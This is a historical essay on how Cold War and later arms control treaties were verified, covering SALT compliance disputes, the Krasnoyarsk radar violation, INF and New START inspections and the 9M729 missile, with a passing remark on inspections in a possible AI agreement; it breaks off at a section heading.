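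In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets still complained in 1978 that the shelters made it harder to distinguish silos for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those for the MIRVed version. The Americans stopped using them in May 1979, and SALT II banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet concern. It closely resembled the American objection to the Soviet net, and in both cases the accused country removed the cover but denied having done anything wrong.

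The Soviets also asked about 177 launchers for the retired Atlas and Titan I missiles, fearing that the United States could reactivate them. The launchers had gone out of service by 1966, and more than 85 percent either no longer belonged to the American government or were leased to state and local authorities. The Soviets dropped the matter after receiving information on the launchers' condition. Two other complaints concerned large American radars. One was about a radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, and the other was about radars used mostly to warn of submarine-launched missiles. Washington replied that the radars were for permitted purposes such as early warning and tracking objects in space. The Soviets also doubted that the Americans had properly dismantled an unfinished missile-defense site in Montana, so the American delegation showed them photographs from before and after the work.

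The remaining complaint was that American newspapers had printed stories on alleged Soviet violations just before the 1975 special session. The Soviets considered this a breach of the Commission's privacy rule.

### SALT II and encrypted telemetry

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would respect its limits and broadly did so until the Reagan administration abandoned it in 1986. The treaty went further than SALT I by limiting the characteristics of missiles as well as the number of launchers. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and changes to existing types had to be small.

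Photographs were not enough to check these rules, so the Americans also relied heavily on telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends to its makers during a test flight. Telemetry helped them estimate a missile's throw-weight, which SALT II limited, and its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and the Soviets wanted to keep secret. Krass reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how well American satellites could intercept it.

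The CIA wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry from missile tests. Other parts of the American government apparently wanted to keep the option for themselves, and the United States never proposed a ban. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but didn't define what counted as impeding. Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defense minister, said in 1979 that the Soviets would not encrypt the essential information. American newspapers later reported that they had encrypted all the telemetry from some tests of a missile that NATO called the SS-X-25.

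The Soviets had declared the SS-X-24 as their one new type of missile and claimed that the SS-X-25 was a modernized version of the SS-13. The Reagan administration considered the SS-X-25 a second new type, which SALT II prohibited. To settle the dispute, the Americans needed good estimates of the weights and payloads of the SS-X-25 and the SS-13, and encryption made these harder to obtain.

The United States raised the encryption problem in the Commission, though without much enthusiasm, according to the SIPRI study. The Soviets reportedly asked which data the Americans needed and were not getting. An honest answer would have revealed what American systems could and could not intercept, so the Americans did not give one. In January 1984 President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule on encryption.

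Krass doubted that encryption was an attempt to cheat in secret, because it was sure to attract attention. It may have been a response to perceived American violations, or a way of pressing Washington to ratify the treaty. Both explanations are plausible, but neither resolves the American complaint that encryption made the SS-X-25 harder to judge. A simple code can make telemetry unreadable, while hiding a silo from a satellite takes extensive camouflage, so limits that depend on data from the monitored side are much more fragile than limits on large structures.

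### Two readings of the record

Officials in the Ford and Carter administrations concluded the Soviet Union had complied with the main limits. The Pentagon paper that Connor forwarded found no clear violation that harmed American security. Graybeal told the Senate that the late dismantling was the only violation he knew of, and that it broke the Commission's procedures rather than the Interim Agreement. These officials had a stake in that conclusion. Ford hoped the Pentagon paper would answer critics, and the State Department's account appeared during the campaign for SALT II.

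Critics thought Moscow was cheating systematically. Melvin Laird, who had been Nixon's defense secretary when SALT I was signed, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had violated their agreements repeatedly and contemptuously. Graybeal replied that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably." The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the Soviets deliberately left terms in SALT I undefined to protect weapons they were about to test. Other critics, whom the SIPRI study quotes at length, believed the Soviets carefully kept each violation ambiguous enough for Washington to excuse it.

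The SS-19 supports the Heritage Foundation's argument well, since the Soviet delegation refused a definition that would have excluded a missile already in development, but it does not show that Moscow broke its promises. Graybeal thought that the Soviets cared about the letter of an agreement and that its "spirit" was an American invention. Anyone who expected them to honor unilateral American statements would find a good deal of cheating, but very little of it violated the agreed text.

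One critic also complained that the Soviet strategic threat had tripled or quadrupled under SALT I. Much of that growth came from putting more warheads on permitted launchers. According to a study that the NRO has declassified, the features that the 1972 agreements protected from concealment were a declining share of those that mattered for strategic stability. Because the limits were chosen for their visibility, compliance with them was weak evidence about the rest of the arms race.

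The Reagan administration adopted much of the critics' view and added charges under the ABM Treaty. The most important concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Others involved radars that looked too easy to move, quick reloading of interceptor launchers, and air-defense missiles that might have some ability to stop long-range missiles. In 1987 the administration accused Moscow of illegally deploying a missile-defense radar at Gomel, where parts of dismantled radars had turned up near an electronics plant. The Soviets let an American team examine the parts, which were not assembled, and destroyed them the following winter after further American complaints. Washington also suspected Moscow of preparing a nationwide missile defense, the main thing the treaty banned, but the Soviet Union never built one.

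A large violation could in principle have gone undetected. American critics imagined 500 MIRVed missiles hidden in ordinary-looking factory buildings. Krass thought this absurd, because the missiles were 25 to 30 meters long and a huge number of people would have had to keep the secret for years. His working rule was that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to hide. The rule is reasonable for silos and submarines but failed badly for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly producing when Krass wrote. How far it applies depends on what the weapon looks like and how much space it needs.

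### The tally

The table below roughly sorts the main questions, except for the Krasnoyarsk radar. It includes the pipeline fires, which Washington never raised with Moscow, and omits the dispute over press leaks.

| Judgment | Soviet conduct | American conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of agreed procedures | Late dismantling of old launchers; inaccurate report on test launchers | None established |
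| Exploited ambiguity | SS-19 missile | None established |
| Ambiguous activity that ended or that the sides clarified | SA-5 radar tests; increased concealment; net over a test silo; Kamchatka radar | Shelters over Minuteman silos; dismantling of the Montana site |
| False alarm | Command-post silos; pipeline fires | Atlas and Titan I launchers; Shemya and other warning radars |
| Unresolved dispute under SALT II | Encrypted telemetry; SS-X-25 missile | None in these sources |

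The late dismantling is the only confirmed violation in the strict sense, because Moscow admitted it. Nobody has shown that either side exceeded the 1972 limits on working launchers. Construction was usually detected quickly, within about two months for the Kamchatka radar, but identifying the SA-5 radar with reasonable confidence took more than a year. In five of the fourteen SALT I cases (the SA-5 tests, the wider concealment, the net, the late dismantling and the Minuteman shelters), the side responsible stopped, reduced or corrected what it was doing. Most of the others ended with an explanation or a clarification of the rules, and the two sides left the SS-19 to the SALT II talks.

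## The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge, half-built radar near the town of Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union denied for six years that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, then admitted that it did. This was the only major violation of the 1972 agreements that Moscow ever conceded. Soviet papers made public later show why officials broke the treaty, which historians can seldom establish.

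### The rule on early-warning radars

An early-warning radar detects incoming missiles at long range. The treaty allowed both sides to have such radars, but Article VI(b) required new ones to be on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward. Agreed Statement F, a supplement to the treaty, covered all large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically rather than by turning a dish. Away from the periphery, a country could build one only at a permitted missile-defense site or test range, or for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which gave the American delegation its instructions for the treaty's 1988 review, included this list.

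The rule was meant to give early warning of a nationwide missile defense, which Article I banned. Such a defense needs battle-management radars, which track incoming warheads and direct interceptors toward them. A radar deep inside a country, looking across its own territory, is better placed for this than one on the border. These radars also take years to build, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a 1988 meeting that this meant "we could see them coming," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A country that wanted a nationwide defense would have to put up a large illegal building long before the defense worked, and the negotiators were counting on satellites to find it.

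### Construction and discovery

According to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979. It was part of a plan to extend the early-warning network, which had a gap to the northeast.

When a satellite first photographed the site, construction was well advanced. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report, describes a transmitter building with a complete frame and antenna modules three-quarters of the way up its face. Cloud hid the receiver building, 840 meters away. Later pictures showed that it was about 90 percent framed and would probably be 86 meters high.

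The interpreters estimated the starting date by comparing the site with two similar radars they had watched from an earlier stage. The transmitter at Sary-Shagan had reached the same stage about two years after the ground was first disturbed, and the one at Pechora after about two and a half. Construction had therefore probably begun in the first half of 1981. The Pechora comparison is somewhat uncertain because Podvig dates the start of work there to September 1975, about a year later than the interpreters assumed. If he is right, Pechora took only 18 months to reach that stage. The detection lag was therefore between one and a half and two and a half years, and most likely about two. It would be three years and ten months if counted from the government's decision, but satellites could detect only the construction.

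The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Cloud certainly interfered, but the site is well south of the Arctic Circle, so darkness can explain only part of the delay. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), the satellite was on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union, which suggests that nobody had been looking for a radar there. The foundation published its article on August 5, so the secret had lasted only a few weeks in Washington.

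### The charge and the denial

General Richard Ellis, the American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, brought up the radar in 1983 and asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a leaked secret report. Starodubov said the radar would track manned Soviet spacecraft and help check compliance with agreements on outer space. Agreed Statement F allowed radars for both uses anywhere in the country, so the radar would have been legal if these had been its real purposes.

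The Americans had good reasons to doubt the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across some 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. From there it could not follow Soviet manned spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. It might occasionally pick up satellites in higher orbits, but other Soviet radars were better suited to that. Its antennas tilted back by 20 degrees, which suited watching the horizon for missiles. It also closely resembled the radar at Pechora and others that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars.

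In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification. Unusually, the charge persuaded many people who distrusted the administration on arms control. Michael Krepon recalls in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Paul Warnke testified at least twice that the radar was illegal. Warnke had suggested in 1967 that the United States could rely on its own monitoring. Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, also said publicly that the radar was illegal.

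### What the photographs left open

The photographs established that the radar existed, where it stood and which way it faced. They also did a lot to discredit the Soviet claim that it was for tracking spacecraft, because analysts could calculate what the radar could detect. The photographs could not show whether it was for early warning or battle management.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center concluded that the Abalakovo radar was for early warning, partly because its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of older Soviet early-warning radars. The antennas of the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees, a small difference on which to base a judgment. In 1988 the Soviets wanted to classify radars by their measurable features, and Washington instructed its delegation to answer that features visible to NTM would give "only ambiguous conclusions." Washington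 had decided that a radar's role depended on the other systems it worked with.

American officials disagreed among themselves. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense. Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA told Congress that the radar's tracking data could feed a missile defense, but cautioned that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build one. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, had written that some analysts found the radar less suitable for battle management than others did. It was fixed, exposed to direct attack and susceptible to interference from nuclear explosions.

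One argument that the radar was meant for battle management was that its inland site gave about six minutes less warning, which made it an odd choice for an early-warning radar. The CIA explained the choice convincingly in a memorandum of June 1986. It said that the radar would close the last gap in the Soviet network and track missiles for about as long as the other radars did, and that an inland position would help it predict where warheads would land. It also said that the Soviets had chosen the exact spot for logistics and cost. Soviet sources later supported most of this, but the agency kept the memorandum secret until 2000.

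An early-warning radar and a battle-management radar were both illegal at that site, so the Americans could be sure of the violation without knowing the radar's purpose. The purpose determined how dangerous the violation was. Early in 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security. Uncertainty about the radar's purpose would have been much more damaging if the rule had depended on what the building was used for, as a rule on computing inside a data center would.

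### The visit in 1987

By 1987 outsiders could also see the site in a commercial satellite photograph. In early September of that year, the Soviets let a group of Americans walk around it.

The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged the visit for a group that included members of Congress, the American scientist Thomas Cochran and journalists. In February he had proposed showing Americans the laser test site at Sary Shagan, to disprove Washington's claims about Soviet laser weapons. The Communist Party's Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov did get permission for the Krasnoyarsk visit. Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and that nobody interfered.

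The visitors found an unfinished building and thought the work was shoddy. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* judged that the tour added little to what Americans already knew, and found it more interesting that it had happened at all. Shultz later told Shevardnadze that the visit had "confirmed what we already knew": the Soviets were building a large phased-array radar there. The American demand did not change. Hoffman thinks the visit undercut both American propaganda and the Soviet lie, but it did not persuade those most worried about battle management. In 1988 twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, still thought battle management was the radar's likely purpose.

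The visitors could hardly have settled that question, because the radar was unfinished and much of the argument that it was meant for battle management concerned what the Soviets might later connect to it. Trained inspectors with access to design documents and computers might have learned more. The tour did reveal a change in Soviet politics, since the government was showing Americans its most controversial building when a few months earlier it had been ashamed to show old lasers.

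### What Soviet officials knew

Vitaly Katayev worked on arms control in the Central Committee's defense department. On December 24, 1986, he wrote a reference note for his superiors on a speech in which Gates had accused Moscow of violating the treaty. Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty," because its antenna faced the interior. He also noted that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this. Soviet officials kept to that explanation in public for almost three more years.

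Two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, described the original decision in a book that Krepon quotes. A legal radar covering the same direction would have had to be built somewhere like Noril'sk, in the far north, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure for construction. After a long internal debate, the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, mainly because it was cheaper. Savel'yev and Detinov add that nobody imagined the political trouble this would cause.

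Podvig writes that the Soviets planned to classify the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-surveillance station, hoping to avoid a conflict with the treaty. The classification was partly accurate, because the radar would also have tracked objects in space. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and Podvig concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar.

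The military benefit was small. Only missiles on American Trident submarines in the Pacific could have exploited the gap, and Podvig judged them very unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike because they could not destroy well-protected targets. The Soviets could also have asked for an exception, most obviously in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that they should have negotiated enough flexibility on location to get the coverage they needed.

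Later events support the early-warning explanation. After the ABM Treaty lapsed in 2002, Russia built a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, near the old site, that covers much the same sector. *Early warning*, an online inventory of Russian radars, lists it as operational in 2026.

### Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow's main countercharge was about American early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. The United States already had radars at both places when it signed the treaty, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with phased-array models. The Soviets argued that Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's own territory. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat, told Shultz that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 had been a phased array, and that the new ones would have been legal in Connecticut but not in Greenland.

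The Americans replied that the treaty had accepted the existing radars and allowed their modernization. When Shevardnadze asked whether the Thule radar was a phased array, Shultz could not say. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, said it did not matter. Shevardnadze proposed letting Soviet experts visit Thule and promised to drop the complaint if they found no violation. Shultz answered that a visit would only show a radar undergoing modernization.

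The Soviet argument was better than its timing suggests. Article VII, the treaty's modernization clause, covers missile-defense systems and their components, and an early-warning radar is not obviously either. But the treaty did not require the two countries to tear down their old radars, and it did not clearly rule out replacing them in the same place. The dispute over the American radars therefore resembled the 1970s disputes over undefined terms. Krasnoyarsk was a new radar at a new site, so the Soviet Union could not defend it as a replacement for an existing one.

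Moscow mostly used the complaint for bargaining. In a memorandum of November 21, 1987, Shevardnadze and five other senior officials recalled earlier Soviet offers to mothball all three radars and have both sides drop their claims (*Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, National Security Archive, in translation). The Americans refused any such trade.

### From deadlock to demolition

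On October 23, 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev told Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling it would be acceptable. The November memorandum listed dismantling as a last resort, to be offered in exchange for a promise by both countries not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have restricted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defenses. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Karpov made the offer publicly in July 1988.

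U.S. officials were debating whether to declare the radar a "material breach," a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. That would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending the treaty. Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set out the arguments for Reagan that month. Most officials thought the radar qualified, because the construction already completed had used up some of the warning time the rule was supposed to provide. Opponents of a declaration pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, so Washington might look weak if it declared a material breach and then did nothing.

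The treaty review in Geneva that summer ended in deadlock. The Americans insisted that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up the foundations rather than just remove equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Americans afterward announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. Gorbachev then proposed turning the station into an international center for space research. Shultz was willing to discuss a research center only if no part of the phased-array radar remained.

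In September 1989, Shevardnadze admitted to Secretary of State James Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the station was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money, and promised that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He also claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memorandum. Demolition followed in the early 1990s.

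| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of construction to discovery (July 1983) | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Discovery to public charge (January 1984) | 6 months |
| Public charge to halt in construction (October 1987) | 3 years, 9 months |
| Public charge to promise to dismantle (September 1989) | 5 years, 8 months |

### Detection, deterrence and correction

Satellite monitoring found the radar years before it could operate. American interpreters expected the exterior to be complete by 1986, and other estimates put the start of operation in 1987 or 1988. Washington therefore learned of the radar about a third of the way through the work and had roughly four years to respond. The radar could not have defended the country by itself, since a nationwide defense would also have needed many more interceptors and radars to guide them. Monitoring thus gave the kind of warning that the negotiators had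 hoped for in 1972. The detection itself was less impressive, because the satellites missed an enormous building in the open for about two years. A smaller or faster project might have been complete before it was found.

Monitoring did not deter the violation, although Soviet planners could hardly have expected to keep an 86-meter building secret and had prepared an explanation for it. Under the threshold model, cheating should not have been worthwhile, since the probability of detection was close to one. The planners seem to have misjudged the loss from being caught. They expected to argue about the radar's purpose, and the compliance disputes of the 1970s gave them little reason to fear anything worse. They were right for several years, and by early 1985 the Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow but had taken no countermeasures.

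Monitoring may have deterred other violations even though it did not prevent this one. The Soviet Union was building a series of large radars in these years, and Pike, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the one at Abalakovo an isolated event. The others may have been built in legal locations because of satellite monitoring, or because those locations were convenient. The Soviet sources do not settle which, because they explain only the violation.

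The Soviet Union corrected the violation mainly for political reasons. The United States learned very little more about the radar between 1983 and 1989, and neither the commercial photograph nor the congressional visit changed its position. But the new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces, and the United States would not sign one while the radar stood. If Ustinov's generation had remained in power, the same photographs might have led only to more denials.

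Satellite photographs gave the American demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar much of its force. Congress backed the finding of a violation in 1987, overwhelmingly in the Senate and unanimously in the House. It would have been much harder to hold up a major treaty over something as debatable as the SS-19 or the SA-5 tests. The rule at Krasnoyarsk concerned the radar's location and direction, which a satellite could photograph, so even people who wanted new agreements with Moscow accepted that it had to be dismantled.

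## How agreements with on-site inspection fared

The Americans who toured the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1987 went by Soviet invitation and learned little that the US government did not already know. The INF Treaty, signed that December, gave American officers the right to inspect Soviet missile bases, and they began doing so in July 1988. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles were carried on trucks, so checking that none were left required far more access than counting silos.

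### Destroying the INF missiles

The inspections began on July 1, 1988, at an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities and the United States 31. In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams made 31. They recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. An American team chose one missile and one launcher of each Soviet type at random and measured them. Later inspectors used these measurements to tell banned equipment from permitted.

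Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. By May 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 129 American inspection teams took part over three years.

Inspections continued until 2001. By then the Americans had made 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. Only a minority were short-notice inspections, of which the treaty allowed each side 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. More than three-quarters of the American inspections must therefore have been of other kinds, such as recording declared missiles, observing their destruction or confirming that a base had closed. The short-notice inspections also went only to places on the declared lists.

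The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that the administration had oversold inspection. According to the article, President Reagan had helped persuade the public that earlier treaties could not be verified, so he needed visible inspections to make his own treaty look better. That was probably part of the motive, but inspectors also answered some questions that satellites could not.

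### What inspectors could tell apart

The hardest of these questions arose at Votkinsk, the factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Both left by rail in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Satellites could not measure that difference inside a closed railcar.

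Up to 30 Americans lived outside the plant and watched its gates around the clock. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. When a railcar large enough to hold a banned missile came out, they measured it and could scan the missile inside. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Roland Lajoie, the general who led the inspectors, explained in *A Status Report on INF Inspections* that the American side had pressed hardest for this arrangement.

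Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where much less was at stake because the plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner for measuring vehicles, while the Soviets at Magna had four cameras and a striped pole.

At missile bases the two sides used a different test. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, and the Americans worried that it might hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how a special team took reference measurements of both types in the summer of 1989. At later inspections,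 the Americans measured each canister from the outside. If a reading differed from the reference by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Americans could also have one canister opened at random, whatever its reading.

These procedures led to disputes of their own. On March 1, 1990, the Soviets refused to let a missile leaving Votkinsk pass through the new American X-ray scanner, because they had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. The railcar sat in the American compound until March 9, when the Soviets took it out, along with two others, without allowing any scans. They did open the first missile's canister when the Americans demanded it. Secretary of State Baker protested to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to the plant. By the end of the month the scanner was running under revised procedures, according to the Federation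 of American Scientists. By looking inside the canister, the Americans could settle their main worry about the first missile the day it left, whereas the command-post silos of the 1970s had taken more than three years to explain.

### The undeclared SS-23s

In the same month, Washington learned that the inspections had missed banned SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had given to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, and the missiles were not on the Soviet list.

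*Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (Roanoke Times, 1990) reported that a U.S. military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Three weeks later, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported that an East German news report had prompted Washington to ask Moscow, which confirmed the transfers to all three countries. The missiles had gone unnoticed for more than two years, despite American satellites and hundreds of inspections. They might have remained secret much longer without the revolutions of 1989, which brought down the communist governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

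Congressman Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, blamed poor intelligence. In 1988 the Pentagon estimated that the Soviets had more than 75 SS-23s, but Moscow declared 200 when it signed the treaty and another 39 when the treaty took effect. The Americans knew so little about the number of SS-23s that they had no good reason to suspect that more were missing from the list.

Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because it transferred the SS-23 missiles before the INF Treaty was signed. Washington accused it of bad faith, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). As in the SS-19 dispute, the Soviets had exploited a gap in the text. The new owners eventually chose to destroy the missiles, without INF inspectors, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes. Few missiles were involved, but the episode shows that a treaty with inspections can still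 leave out weapons kept at sites that inspectors may not visit.

### Counting warheads under START and New START

The INF Treaty banned an entire class of missiles, so a single one was enough to prove a violation. START and New START allowed each side hundreds of missiles and limited the warheads on them, but inspectors could not count every warhead.

START, in force from 1994 to 2009, provided for 12 types of inspection. Before START, Woolf explains, the Americans had used satellites to estimate how many missiles left Soviet factories. But the satellites were not always overhead, and heavy traffic made it hard to pick out the vehicles carrying missiles. START put inspectors at the factory gates and gave every mobile missile a serial number, so inspectors could discover an extra missile at a declared base during any surprise visit.

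Under START, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads. Each side could make ten surprise inspections a year to check that a missile carried no more than that number. The host could cover the front of the missile, so inspectors did not necessarily learn the real number if it was lower.

New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the number actually on each missile. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The total of 18 was lower than START's 28 surprise visits, but one visit could now serve two purposes, and Russia had only about 34 sites to inspect, down from 60.

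*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads. They arrived at short notice and named a base, and the host then had an hour to stop movement there. The inspectors chose one missile. The host either showed them its front section in place or removed it and took it to a storage building, while the inspectors kept the section in view so that nobody could take warheads off. Each re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead on its way down, had its own cover. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the number declared for that missile. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

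Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Over three years it is 96 percent. If the country cheats on only five missiles, the chance falls to 12 percent a year. Ten checks a year are therefore a good deterrent to large violations but would probably miss a small one, which fits the American standard of detecting militarily significant violations.

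The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020. Full quotas for nine years would have totaled 324, so both sides used essentially every inspection they were allowed.

Most of the disputes were about what inspectors could see. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russian covers sometimes kept Americans from confirming the number of warheads on a missile. Russian inspectors had the same complaint about hard covers on the American Trident II, and feared that the missile could carry more than eight warheads. U.S. inspectors found that Russia could often drive its mobile launchers off a base within an hour.

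A more serious dispute concerned launchers that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted under New START. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes to some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers were irreversible, and that the United States would exceed its launcher limit if those launchers were counted. The United States replied that the conversions met the treaty's terms. Inspectors had examined the equipment, but the two governments disagreed about what counted as a conversion, as they had once disagreed about what counted as a heavy missile.

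Morić and Korda observe that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. The lack of discoveries could mean that inspections deterred cheating at declared bases, that neither side wanted to cheat, or that a cheater would have used a place inspectors never visited.

### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's inspectors, who work for an international organization in The Hague, also routinely visit declared chemical plants. They watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 metric tons in all. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

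In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. A state that demanded one might have to reveal its intelligence, and if inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, a guilty government would appear innocent.

Members of the convention had grounds to suspect hidden stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under inspection in September 2017. Six months later, somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but the organization's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Inspection of declared stockpiles worked well, but challenge inspections, the tool for finding hidden ones, were never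 used. A right to demand challenge inspections in an AI agreement could easily go unused too.

### A banned missile after the inspectors left

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on May 31, 2001, as the treaty specified, but its ban had no end date. Over the following years, Russia developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly much farther than 500 kilometers.

Dan Coats, the U.S. director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had violated the treaty. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as legal, so analysts could establish the violation only by working out that both kinds of test used the same missile.

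The tests began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, so detection probably took several years, though the United States has not published exactly when it became sure. Russia denied the charge. After American officials publicly named the missile in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed but claimed a maximum range of 480 kilometers. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés. The United States did not attend, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range. Russia in turn claimed that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

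Russia never corrected the violation. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019. By then, several Russian battalions had the missile. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, in one case over more than 1,200 kilometers.

Russia cheated after the inspectors had left, but inspections under the old rules would probably not have stopped it. They covered one factory gate, at Votkinsk, and places that had once housed the original INF missiles. A different company, in Yekaterinburg, developed the 9M729. An inspector at a base could have measured the missile but would have struggled to prove its range.

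The contrast with Krasnoyarsk is more useful. In both cases national intelligence found the violation and Moscow denied it for years. But anyone could see from a photograph where the radar stood, while the case against the 9M729 rested on secret flight data that Washington was reluctant to release. Moscow also had more reason to give way in 1989, because it wanted a new treaty.

### The end of New START

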